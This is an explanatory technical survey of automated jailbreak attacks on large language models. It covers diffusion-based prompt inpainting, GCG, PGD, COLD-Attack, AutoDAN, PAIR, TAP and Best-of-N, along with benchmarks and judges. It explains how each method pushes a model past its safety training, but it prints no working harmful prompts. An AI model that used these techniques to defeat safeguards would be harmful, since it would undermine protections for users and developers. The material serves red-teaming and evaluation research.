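# Diffusion models as generators of adversarial prompts and jailbreaks against large language models

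## Jailbreaks, diffusion language models and how attacks are scored

Large language models generate text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To build an assistant, developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. People wrote and revised the first jailbreaks by hand. Researchers have since automated the work, and since late 2024 some have used text diffusion models, which start from a passage of noise or blanks and fill in the whole passage over several steps.

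### Why finding a jailbreak is an inverse problem

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search. There is a target model LLM, a harmful goal $G$, and a judge, which is a function that decides whether an answer fulfils the goal. The attacker must

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \mathrm{True},$$

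where $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all token sequences of any length. The prompt $P$ need not resemble the goal at all, as long as the answer to it serves the goal. And the judge is part of the definition, so a different judge makes different prompts count as jailbreaks.

What makes the search hard is its direction. A language model takes a prompt $x$ and gives probabilities for a response $y$, written $q(y \mid x)$. An attacker has a fair idea of the response and needs the prompt. Lüdke and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, call this an inverse problem, and they put much of the inefficiency of existing attacks down to the way most deployed models work. Those models are autoregressive: they write from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a text of $L$ tokens is then a product,

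$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive language model predicts each token from the text before it, so it is easy to compute the probability of a response given a prompt. The model does not directly give the probability of earlier tokens given later ones. Recovering the prompt from the response exactly would require comparing how probable the response is under every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ prompts of twenty tokens. Attackers therefore search for a prompt instead, which takes a lot of compute.

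A diffusion model learns to fill blanks anywhere in a text instead of generating it in one fixed direction, so it can fill in a blank prompt in front of a fixed response. INPAINTING, the attack of Lüdke and colleagues, uses this idea.

### Masked diffusion

Diffusion models come from image generation. A fixed procedure adds noise to real data until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to remove the noise in small steps. Applying this to text requires a definition of noise. In masked diffusion, adding noise means replacing tokens with a mask symbol.

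Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the version that most of the attack papers rely on. Take the sentence *Our train leaves at nine tonight* and treat each word as one token. The forward process draws a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token independently with probability $t$. At $t = 0.5$ about half the words go, and the result might be:

Our □ leaves □ □ tonight

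The network, which Nie and colleagues call a mask predictor, takes this as input and gives, for every blank, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It uses the words on both sides, so *tonight* already bears on the blank before it. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in B}\bigl(-\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\bigr)\right],$$

in which $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ the masked one and $B$ the set of positions that hold a blank. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training texts, noise levels and random choices of what to mask. Suppose the network gives *train* a probability of 0.2, *at* 0.8 and *nine* 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.22 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.14, and the weight $1/t = 2$ doubles that to 8.27. Better guesses lower the figure. The weight is there because a text at noise level $t$ has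 $tL$ blanks on average; without it, heavily masked texts would dominate the training simply by having more blanks to guess.

This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering it raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to real sentences. An autoregressive model instead gives the exact probability of a sentence, and Nie and colleagues caution that likelihood figures for the two kinds of model are not directly comparable.

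To write, the model starts from blanks alone and runs the process backwards. In a denoising step from noise level $t$ down to $s$, it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the others again. The share that it masks again is $s/t$ on average. Three equal steps might go like this:

| Noise level | Predictions masked again | Sentence after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
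| 1 to 2/3 | 4 of 6 | □ train □ □ □ tonight |
| 2/3 to 1/3 | 2 of 4 | Our train □ at □ tonight |
| 1/3 to 0 | 0 of 2 | Our train leaves at nine tonight |

In principle, the predictions to keep at each step are chosen at random. Nie and colleagues also tried remasking the predictions in which the model had the least confidence, and this worked well. Once a word is kept, it does not change in later steps.

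Using more steps slows generation but improves quality, because the model has more chances to take its earlier choices into account. Within one step, it draws each word without regard to what it is drawing for the other blanks. If it had drawn the fourth and fifth words of the example in the same step, it could have taken *from* out of "from Leeds tonight" and *nine* out of "at nine tonight", producing "from nine".

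Inpainting is the same procedure with some of the text held fixed. One could fix *at nine tonight* and have the model write the first three words, or fix an entire response and have it write the prompt. Instruction tuning, however, only trains the model to write responses from prompts. Nie and colleagues tune their model on prompt-response pairs in which they mask only the response. This is one reason to distinguish a base model from its instruction-tuned version here. Lüdke and colleagues use base models to generate their prompts.

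Three open models recur in the attack literature. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Zhu, You and colleagues (*LLaDA-MoE*, 2025) trained LLaDA-MoE from scratch on about 20 trillion tokens. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1.4 billion of them at a time, because it routes each token through 8 of 64 small sub-networks. For Dream 7B, Ye, Xie and colleagues (*Dream 7B*, 2025) took the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and continued training them with the masked objective on 580 billion tokens.

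### Continuous diffusion and the way back to words

The older approach to text diffusion keeps the kind of noise that image models use. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, assign every word a vector of numbers, its embedding, so that a sentence becomes a sequence of points $x_0$ in a continuous space. The forward process shrinks these vectors and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

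$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

with $\bar\alpha_t$ falling towards zero as the step number $t$ grows, until the sentence has dissolved into noise. A network $f_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to estimate the clean vectors by minimising the squared error $\lVert f_\theta(x_t,t) - x_0\rVert^2$. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

A large advantage of vectors over words is that one can compute gradients with respect to them. Given any differentiable score for a text, one can calculate which direction each vector should move to raise the score, and move it slightly that way between denoising steps. Li and colleagues used this guidance for harmless purposes, such as giving a sentence a chosen syntactic structure. It works just as well with a score that measures how close a target model is to complying. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*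 (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffusionAttacker, an attack by Wang and colleagues that rewrites harmful requests with DiffuSeq, a diffusion model of this family.

The last step, turning the vectors back into words, is difficult because the embeddings of real words are isolated points, and a denoised vector can land between them. In the example, the fifth vector might end up about halfway between *nine* and *noon*. Li and colleagues found that their model's vectors did fail to settle on single words. They changed the training so that the network predicts the clean vectors at every noise level. At generation time, they added what they call the clamping trick, which replaces every predicted vector with the nearest word embedding before the next step.

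In *CoDAR*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that this rounding step, more than diffusion itself, explains why continuous models fell behind masked ones. They trained two decoders to recover tokens from their vectors. A simple classifier that handles each position separately recovered 15.4% of tokens from 64-dimensional vectors and 29.7% from 768-dimensional ones. An autoregressive Transformer with access to the whole sequence recovered 84.1% and 91.5%. In the sentence about the train, a classifier that sees only the fifth position has to guess between *nine* and *noon*, while a decoder that also sees *tonight* can rule out *noon*.

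This matters especially to an attacker, because a target model accepts tokens and an optimised vector is useless until it is converted into them. *Diffusion Language Models*, an experimental comparison from 2026, points out that small shifts in embedding space can change the meaning a great deal. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) describes several recent continuous models as competitive with masked ones, but they still need a decoder trained to convert vectors back into tokens.

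### Diffusion models as attackers and as victims

Below, the diffusion model is the attacker, and the target is usually an ordinary autoregressive model. Other papers study how to jailbreak diffusion models themselves. *The Devil behind the mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the safety training of these models fails on prompts that mix text with masked gaps. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports that they resist attacks designed for autoregressive models but fail when a harmful request is placed inside a harmless-looking structure. The two kinds of work are easy to confuse because they use some of the same models. Dream, for example, is the target in Wen and colleagues' reported success rate of up to 100%, but it writes the prompts in Lüdke and colleagues' experiments. In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) separate the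 two and count four papers of each kind, so there is still little evidence on diffusion models as attackers of language models.

### Access, success rates and sample budgets

Attacks differ in how much access to the target they require. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. With grey-box access, which JailbreakBench labels "logprob", the attacker sees the probabilities of output tokens. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the output text, as is usually the case for users of commercial models. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the prompts without the target, or on another model, and then tries them on the target. Chao and colleagues note that transfer from an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attack tailored to a defence could achieve.

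Authors use the labels "black-box" and "white-box" differently. In PAIR, one language model rewrites a prompt after reading the target's replies. The attack needs only text, and JailbreakBench lists it as black-box. Lüdke and colleagues class it as white-box, apparently because it runs against each target directly. Comparing tables from different papers therefore requires checking what access each attack used.

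The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it works under a stated rule. The rule includes a sample budget, which is the number of different prompts the attack may try for each request. Lüdke and colleagues count a request as broken if any sampled prompt gets a harmful answer. They generate 2,000 prompts per request against open models and 100 against ChatGPT-5. Dumitrescu and colleagues run 20 generation episodes per request.

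ASR depends heavily on the budget, meaning the number of tries an attack is allowed. If each prompt independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, the same attack on the same target has an expected ASR of 0.1% with one try, 9.5% with 100 and 86.5% with 2,000. Counting any success is a sensible rule for a defender, since a real attacker can also try again, but it makes an ASR nearly impossible to interpret without its budget.

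### Benchmarks and judges

Most of the test material comes from three collections of harmful requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues (2023), has 520 requests written by a language model, and many are repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for much the same instructions about explosives, so an attack that succeeds on that one request gets credit for about 5% of the benchmark. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues (2024), covers a wider range of topics, including copyright infringement, and comes with implementations of attacks and defences and its own classifier.

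JailbreakBench is the smallest, with 100 distinct requests in ten categories, so each request counts for one percentage point of ASR. Of these requests, 55 were written for the benchmark, 18 came from AdvBench, and 27 came from HarmBench and a related competition, so results on the three benchmarks are not fully independent. Each request is paired with an affirmative response, which INPAINTING holds fixed. JailbreakBench also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics to detect models and defences that refuse everything.

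A person or a program must then decide which answers count as successes. The crudest method searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none, so it can count useless answers as successes. Souly and colleagues, for example, tried to reproduce an earlier paper's claim that just translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4. GPT-4 had not refused, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

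The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give a yes or a no on whether an answer is an instance of the harmful behaviour in question. StrongREJECT, the judge of Souly and colleagues, grades the answer instead:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A language model first labels the answer as a refusal (1) or not (0). It then rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusal rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores $(0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625$. There are two versions, a rubric for a large hosted model and a small model fine-tuned to reproduce the rubric's grades. Lüdke and colleagues use the small model and count any score above 0.5 as a success. The answer in the example would pass, but if its specificity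 rating were 2, it would score exactly 0.5 and fail.

None of the ratings directly measures whether the content is correct. The rubric wording that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces tells the grading model to note errors in its reasoning, but also to give the higher rating when in doubt. A confident, detailed answer that is wrong could score well.

Two of these papers compared judges with human raters. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and answers, and added 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones. Souly and colleagues had five raters grade 1,361 answers, then converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

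| Judge | What it measures | Agreement with experts (Chao) | False positives (Chao) | Mean error, 0 to 1 (Souly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Absence of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the answer is an instance of the harmful behaviour | 78.3% | 26.8% | 0.090 |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | Whether the answer is a jailbreak, yes or no | 90.7% | 11.6% | – |
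| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | Refusal, specificity, convincingness | – | – | 0.084 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | Refusal, specificity, convincingness | – | – | 0.077 |

String matching does badly in both tests. The HarmBench classifier looks mediocre in one and nearly as good as StrongREJECT in the other, and the choice of answers in each test probably explains much of the difference. Few of the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tried worked well, and their error figures imply that human raters scored at most about a quarter of the answers above zero. A judge does well on such a set if it recognises failures. On the answers that did score above zero, the mean error rises to 0.239 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.244 for the fine-tuned StrongREJECT, so the two perform about equally on the cases that matter most.

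Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the target model less capable. This loss is called the jailbreak tax, and a judge that gives only a yes or a no can miss it.

Judging errors matter more when an attack samples many answers per request. If an attack succeeds when any of 2,000 answers is judged harmful, a single false positive is enough to count a failed attack as a success. The rates in the table can't simply be multiplied by the number of answers, because they come from deliberately difficult examples and a judge's mistakes on similar answers are unlikely to be independent. But a judge that is accurate enough for an attack with one try per request may be far too lenient for an attack with thousands.

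## How gradient-based and search-based attacks find a prompt

Most automated attacks on language models repeatedly propose prompts, score them, and use the scores to choose the next ones. How well this works depends largely on how much the attacker can learn from the scores, which depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can estimate how changing any token of the prompt would affect the score, while a black-box attacker usually sees only a refusal and has to guess what to change.

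### The loss on a target opening

A judge's verdict is a poor guide for a search. Nearly all prompts fail, and a plain "no" doesn't show which of them came close. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a smoother score that most later attacks have kept. The attacker writes down the opening of a compliant answer, $y^*$, and looks for a prompt $x$ that makes this opening likely. The loss to minimise is

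$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x).$$

A loss of 2.3 means that the target would begin its answer this way about 10% of the time, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. Attackers expect a model that has started to comply to continue.

Zou and colleagues use an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. They don't fix the whole answer, because many different answers would serve the attacker. Fixing only the first word, "Sure", would be too loose, since a prompt could get it by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

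### GCG

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short run of tokens that it improves one swap at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a twenty-token suffix allows two million single swaps. That is too many to test at every step, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps.

A language model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Only zeros and ones correspond to real tokens, but the loss is still a differentiable function of these numbers. One backward pass gives a gradient $g$ with an entry for every vocabulary token at every position. The estimated effect of replacing token $u$ with token $v$ is

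$$\mathcal{L}(x_{u \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx g_v - g_u.$$

Each step of GCG then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the $K$ tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw a batch of random swaps from the shortlists and compute the exact loss for each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The first step estimates the change in loss by extending the slope at the current token in a straight line, however far away the new token is. Suppose someone wants a model to begin its answer to a question about trains with *At nine*, and can change only the word *today* in the question. For simplicity, let each word's embedding be a single number $c$, and let the loss be $(c-1)^2$. The current word has $c = 0$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is $-2$, so the estimated change in loss for any other word is $-2c$.

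| New word | Embedding $c$ | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *soon* | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| *tonight* | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| *tomorrow* | 3 | −6 | +3 |

The estimate ranks *tomorrow* first, although it is the only word that raises the loss. The exact loss in the third step would reveal the mistake, but the search computes it only for words on the shortlist. A one-word shortlist would contain only *tomorrow*, and the search would never try *tonight*. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) attributes GCG's failures on complicated objectives and heavily defended models to this kind of error. Its attack keeps the greedy choice but uses a diffusion model to propose the tokens.

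GCG closely resembles an older method, AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps across positions. This made a surprisingly large difference, even with the same number of exact evaluations per step. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open chat model Vicuna-7B produce given harmful strings word for word, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

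The same loop can find one suffix for many requests and several models by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. For 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, at least one suffix worked. They suggest that the GPT models may have been easier because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, in which case the result is weaker evidence of transfer in general. Transfer success rose in the first half of a run and then began to fall while the loss on the source models was still decreasing, which looks like overfitting.

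GCG's other well-known weakness is that its suffixes are gibberish, which makes them easy for perplexity filters to catch.

Several later attacks modify GCG. According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), I-GCG changes the target opening, the starting point and the way tokens are updated, DSN adds a term against refusals, and SlotGCG studies where in the prompt to put the adversarial tokens. AmpleGCG trains a generator on successful suffixes, which brings it closer to the diffusion attacks, but it needs GCG runs to supply the training data. *Breadth Beats Depth* keeps the optimiser and spreads the effort over several short runs instead of one long one. Most gradient-based attacks spend the same effort on every request, according to *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), which instead lengthens the suffix or widens the search when an attempt fails.

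Running an attack for longer does not help against every model. *Snare* (2026) ran GCG against a defence called TrapSuffix and raised the number of steps from 1,000 to 4,000. The average loss kept falling slowly, but the ASR stayed at 0%. A lower loss means that the chosen opening has become more likely, but it may still be very unlikely. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports ASRs for GCG ranging from 97% on an ordinary open model to 1% on one with adversarial safety training.

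### Soft tokens: GBDA and PGD

Instead of testing swaps, an attacker can let each position hold a blend of tokens, adjust the blend by ordinary gradient descent and turn it back into tokens afterwards. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this two years before GCG, to fool text classifiers. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) keeps a row of adjustable numbers $\Theta_i$ for each position $i$, with one number per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the row into probabilities $\pi_i$, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings,

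$$\mathbf{e}(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\,\mathbf{e}(j).$$

During optimisation, GBDA draws random versions of these rows with Gumbel-softmax, which adds noise to $\Theta_i$ and divides by a temperature before applying the softmax. At a low temperature, each draw is close to a single token, but gradients can still pass through it. The loss also penalises unlikely text and drift from the original meaning. At the end, the attacker samples real tokens from $\pi$ until a sample works.

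GBDA was very effective against classifiers, cutting the accuracy of the language model BERT on a news-sorting task from 95.1% to 2.5%. It did badly on jailbreaks, where Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 4% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2.

With the words in the table above, a blend of two thirds *today* and one third *tomorrow* has the embedding $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 = 1$, for which the loss is zero. But the attacker has to send an actual word. *Today* has a loss of 1 and *tomorrow* a loss of 4, so sampling from this blend gives an average loss of 2, which is worse than leaving the question alone. GBDA's noise discourages such blends during the search, but Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that nothing in GBDA forces the underlying probabilities to settle on one token.

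Their attack, PGD, controls the blend directly. After each gradient step, it projects every row back onto the set of valid probabilities, which sets many entries to exactly zero. A further projection limits how spread out the row may be, as measured by the Gini index

$$S(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The blend of *today* and *tomorrow* has an index of $1 - (4/9 + 1/9) \approx 0.44$, while a single word has an index of 0. Lowering the limit on the index therefore pushes each row towards one word. PGD then takes the largest entry at every position, computes the exact loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. In one run on the open model Falcon, PGD narrowed each position from about 65,000 possible tokens to around ten.

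Geisler and colleagues estimate that searches over discrete tokens, like GCG's, typically need more than 100,000 model calls. With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, PGD had an ASR of 87%, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. These rates are probably too high, because responses were judged only by whether they contained stock refusal phrases. The PGD times are also averages over 25 requests run in parallel. GBDA did ten times better than in Zou and colleagues' tests on a similar model, perhaps because Geisler and colleagues first searched through 128 settings for it, so a baseline's weak result may only reflect a lack of tuning.

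PGD narrows but does not close the gap between blends of tokens and actual tokens. Many iterations can pass before the rounded text improves, and Geisler and colleagues conclude that good discrete prompts are much harder to find than good blends.

According to *SPARTA* (2025), which still uses GBDA as a white-box baseline, the method's main limitation is that it can replace tokens but cannot easily insert or delete them. PGD handles this with an adjustable mask that gradually adds or removes tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the PGD loop but replaces the fixed opening with an objective that changes with what the model writes. At each step, it rounds the blend to text, samples several answers from the target and computes the loss from them. Generating these answers adds computation to every step.

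### COLD-Attack, the nearest relative of guided diffusion

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, borrowed an algorithm from controllable text generation, the field that also produced Diffusion-LM. The attack works on a sequence $\tilde{y}$ of logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities. Each requirement becomes an energy function, which is low when the text meets the requirement, and the attack minimises a weighted sum

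$$E(\tilde{y}) = \lambda_1 E_{\text{attack}}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}}(\tilde{y}) + \dots$$

The attack energy is GCG's loss on the target opening. The fluency energy is low when the probabilities at each position match what a language model would predict from the words before it. The search then uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$\tilde{y}^{\,n+1} = \tilde{y}^{\,n} - \eta^n \nabla E(\tilde{y}^{\,n}) + \epsilon^n.$$

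Here $\eta^n$ is the step size and $\epsilon^n$ is Gaussian noise. The noise is large at first so the sequence can escape poor solutions. After the last step, a language model helps decode the logits into text.

COLD-Attack is close to guided diffusion in a continuous space, which also revises all positions together and follows the gradient of a score. But COLD-Attack has no trained denoiser to keep the text plausible, so it uses a hand-weighted fluency term instead.

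COLD-Attack doesn't generate text from left to right, so it can also rephrase a whole request or fit text between two fixed passages of the prompt. The second use resembles inpainting, except that the INPAINTING attack fixes the response instead of parts of the prompt.

On Llama-2, with GPT-4 as the judge, COLD-Attack succeeded on 66% of 50 requests and GCG on 68%, a difference of one request. COLD-Attack took 15 minutes per request and produced prompts with a perplexity of about 25, while GCG took nearly four hours and produced prompts with a perplexity of 5,740. When Guo and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG, its prompts were still far from fluent, with a perplexity of 1,142, and its success rate fell to 28%.

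In the same experiments, GCG's success rate on the open model Mistral was 100% by string matching but only 42% according to GPT-4. This version of GCG stopped optimising as soon as the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, which is the same weak test that string matching uses.

COLD-Attack's weak point is its final conversion to text. GCG and PGD compute the loss of real text at every step, but COLD-Attack produces text only once. Turbal and colleagues argue that this conversion loses precision gained during optimisation, and that such methods therefore struggle to force a reply to start with specific words. Continuous diffusion models have the same problem when they turn vectors back into words.

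### AutoDAN's genetic search

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches over sentences without using gradients. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak and uses a language model to write many variants, which form the first population of a genetic algorithm. The fitness of a prompt is the log-probability of the target opening, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed.

In each round, AutoDAN keeps the fittest prompts unchanged. To fill the remaining places, it draws parents with probabilities given by a softmax over fitness. Between two prompts with fitness −1 and −2, it would pick the fitter one 73% of the time. Pairs of parents exchange sentences, and a language model rewords some of the offspring.

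Liu and colleagues found that the loss stopped falling after a while in this plain version. Exchanging sentences can't improve the words inside them, so they added a search over words. Each word's score is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed over two rounds. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. When they searched over both sentences and words, the loss kept falling.

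AutoDAN needs token probabilities but not gradients, so *CRaFT* (2026) classes it as grey-box. Guo, Yu and colleagues list it among white-box methods and distinguish it from another attack called AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues, which uses gradients and writes a fluent suffix token by token.

AutoDAN's handwritten seed makes the search much easier but keeps the results close to the seed. In the COLD-Attack experiments, AutoDAN's prompts for Vicuna scored 0.96 on Self-BLEU, a measure of shared phrasing on which 1 means near-identical texts, while COLD-Attack's scored 0.48. This similarity makes AutoDAN's prompts less useful for testing a model, because hundreds of variants of one idea may reveal only one weakness.

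*ForgeDAN* (2025) continues the evolutionary approach. It describes AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN that uses more computation, in which agents explore and recombine jailbreak strategies and store them across sessions. *CRaFT* still uses the original AutoDAN as a baseline.

### PAIR and TAP: language models that rewrite prompts

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search algorithm with a conversation. In its method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the prompt, answer and verdict go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes an assessment of the attempt and a new prompt. The target receives only the latest prompt.

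PAIR can run several such conversations in parallel. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones, so PAIR's strength probably comes more from the variety of its first attempts than from refining them.

PAIR made at most 90 queries per request, while GCG made about 256,000. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, and its successful attacks took ten queries on average. Its success rate was 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama-2 and 0% on Claude 2. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests on Vicuna in this test, although Zou and colleagues had reported 99% for a smaller Vicuna. The two tests used different requests, and Chao and colleagues had chosen their judge for its low rate of false positives.

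PAIR's low scores on Llama-2 and Claude 2 show that it lacks a way to detect small improvements. When the target model refuses every prompt, the attacker model gets almost no information about which prompt came closest to working. A gradient or a token probability would still provide that information.

The other danger is that the attacker model changes the question. Suppose the target model is told not to reveal when a certain train leaves. A rewritten prompt might ask how people usually look up train times, which the target would answer without revealing the departure time. Turbal and colleagues see this as the typical failure of prompt rewriting and a source of its high jailbreak tax.

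*Tree of Attacks* (2023) turned PAIR's chain of attempts into a tree. In its method, TAP, an attacker model writes several refinements of each prompt, and an evaluator model prunes the weaker ones. For example, two refinements of each of three surviving prompts would produce six candidates, of which at most three would survive the round. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the tree grows until a prompt succeeds or the tree reaches a maximum depth. PAIR is the special case with one refinement per prompt and no pruning. In the ablations of *Tree of Attacks*, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

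### Best-of-N: random variation

The simplest search loop doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes random changes to a request, sends each version to the target and stops when a judge reports a harmful answer. For text, the changes are superficial, such as turning *when does the train leave* into *wHen deos the trAin leave*. The attack needs only the target's text output, and the attempts can run at the same time.

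A prompt that succeeds once with this method often fails when it is sent again. When the researchers sent their successful text prompts again at temperature 1, where the target's answers vary, only about 30% of the answers were harmful (46.0% for Claude Sonnet and 14.9% for Gemini Pro). They conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system more than any reliable pattern. A developer who tests a new model only once on each of these prompts would therefore underestimate the risk.

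Success grows with the number of tries $N$. The original experiments suggested that it follows a power law, which would make it possible to predict success at large $N$ from small samples. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the curve is not a clean power law, and that an exponential regime seen at large $N$ may only reflect the limited size of the datasets.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which complicates any extrapolation. If half of them succeed with probability 0.1 per try and half with 0.001, the expected ASR after 100 tries is about 55%. If every request had the average probability, 0.0505, it would be over 99%. Results from a few tries mostly reflect the easy requests, not the hard ones that the ASR at large $N$ depends on.

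### Access, cost and fluency

A GCG evaluation scores a known opening of the target's answer in one forward pass, whereas a PAIR query requires the target to generate an answer and two other models to run. Comparing query counts alone therefore exaggerates PAIR's computational advantage, though the counts matter a great deal to an attacker who pays per query or risks being blocked.

| Attack | Access to the target | What it optimises | Unit of cost | Typical fluency |
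|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Suffix tokens, one swap at a time | Backward pass plus a batch of forward passes | Gibberish |
| GBDA | Weights and gradients | Token probabilities, sampled at the end | Forward and backward pass | Poor on jailbreaks, despite a fluency penalty |
| PGD | Weights and gradients | Token blends, rounded at every step | Forward and backward pass, plus a check of the rounded text | Probably poor unless the loss rewards fluency |
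| COLD-Attack | Weights and gradients | Logits, decoded once at the end | Forward and backward pass | Good |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | A population of whole prompts | Forward pass per prompt, plus rewording by a language model | Good, close to the handwritten seed |
| PAIR | Text output | A prompt under revision | Target answer, plus attacker and judge calls | Good |
| TAP | Text output | A tree of prompts | Target answer, plus attacker and evaluator calls | Good |
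| Best-of-N | Text output | Nothing; it samples random variants | Target answer plus a judge call | Readable, with scrambled spelling |

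## The theory of sampling a prompt from a chosen response

GCG, PAIR and most other search attacks start from scratch for every request. Lüdke and colleagues published an alternative in October 2025. If a model has learned how prompts and responses occur together in ordinary text, an attacker can fix the response they want and have the model generate prompts that tend to precede it. The attacker doesn't need to optimise anything for the individual request, because the computation for the search was done during training. Researchers call this amortised search. INPAINTING uses a publicly available diffusion model, so the attacker doesn't have to train one either.

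### Bayes' rule on a small table

Suppose the staff at a station information desk wrote down 100 exchanges. Visitors asked only three different questions, and the staff answered either "At nine" or something else.

| Question | "At nine" | Another answer | Total | Share answered "At nine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does our train leave? | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| When does the café close? | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
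| When does the museum open? | 6 | 24 | 30 | 0.2 |
| All questions | 45 | 55 | 100 | 0.45 |

The counts describe a joint distribution $q(x, y)$ of questions $x$ and answers $y$. An autoregressive model works along the rows: it takes a question and gives the probability of an answer, as in the last column. The attacker wants to work down a column and find out how probable each question is, given the answer "At nine". With $y^*$ for the chosen response, Bayes' rule gives

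$$q(x \mid y^*) = \frac{q(y^* \mid x)\, q(x)}{q(y^*)}.$$

For the train question, this is $0.5 \times 0.6 / 0.45 \approx 0.67$, the same as 30 out of 45. The café question gets 0.20 and the museum question 0.13. There are far too many real prompts to add up a column, so the attacker needs a model that has learned to sample from this distribution directly.

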